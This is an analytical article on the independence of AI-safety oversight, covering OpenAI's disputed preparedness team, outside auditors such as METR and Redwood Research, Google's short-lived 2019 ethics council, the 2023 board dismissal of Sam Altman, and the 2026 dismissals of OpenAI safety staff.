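OpenAI has since strengthened some controls, but its arrangements for overseeing severe risks are in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team and given the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It told Constantin that the research leaders for each type of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

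The two accounts describe much the same structure and differ mainly over whether it still amounts to a team. Placing specialists close to the developers should help them hear about problems early. But the cyber and biology specialists might each find a model tolerable even though their combined results would show it to be dangerous. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could still review the results together, but both are part of management.

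Outside assessors could provide some of the missing independence. OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate its models' behaviour in the attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees urged the company in October to keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors.

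Outside auditors often see a company at only one moment and lack context, and companies may withhold sensitive information from them. Working inside the company for months would reduce these problems, but it could also make the auditors more dependent on the company's goodwill. They would be a stronger check if they could report directly to the SSC and if management alone could not end their access.

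### Who can remove the overseer?

A reporting line offers little protection if someone else can remove the overseer. In 2019 Google announced an eight-person external advisory council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later. Employees had petitioned Google to remove controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, had resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council.

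The council had not blocked any product, so there is no reason to think Google ended it as punishment for unwelcome advice. Schuett and colleagues conclude that a company must choose the first members carefully. The case also suggests that being outside the company does not by itself make a body independent. Google could end the council on its own, and a fixed-term contract paid in advance would have made this harder.

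OpenAI's board had a much stronger position in November 2023. Sam Altman reported to the directors, who could legally dismiss him and did so on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

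The directors had formal authority to remove the chief executive but could not keep the company running without its staff. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the board as the final check. A chief executive with loyal employees and investors may survive a dismissal, and later directors will know this.

But the directors also weakened their own case by explaining little publicly, which left employees with almost no way to judge Altman's sudden removal. The directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett considers it hard to tell whether an internal audit team would have changed anything. Such a team might at least have shown the directors that their suspicions were wrong, or given them documented findings to present to staff.

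Staff lower down have much less protection. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR and said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

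OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, including safety staff. But colleagues who see an investigator dismissed may become more cautious about what they tell the next one, even if the dismissal was fair. US supervisors expect a large bank's directors to approve the removal of its chief risk officer. If a similar rule had covered employees who work with outside investigators, the SSC could have examined the allegations before OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his colleague.
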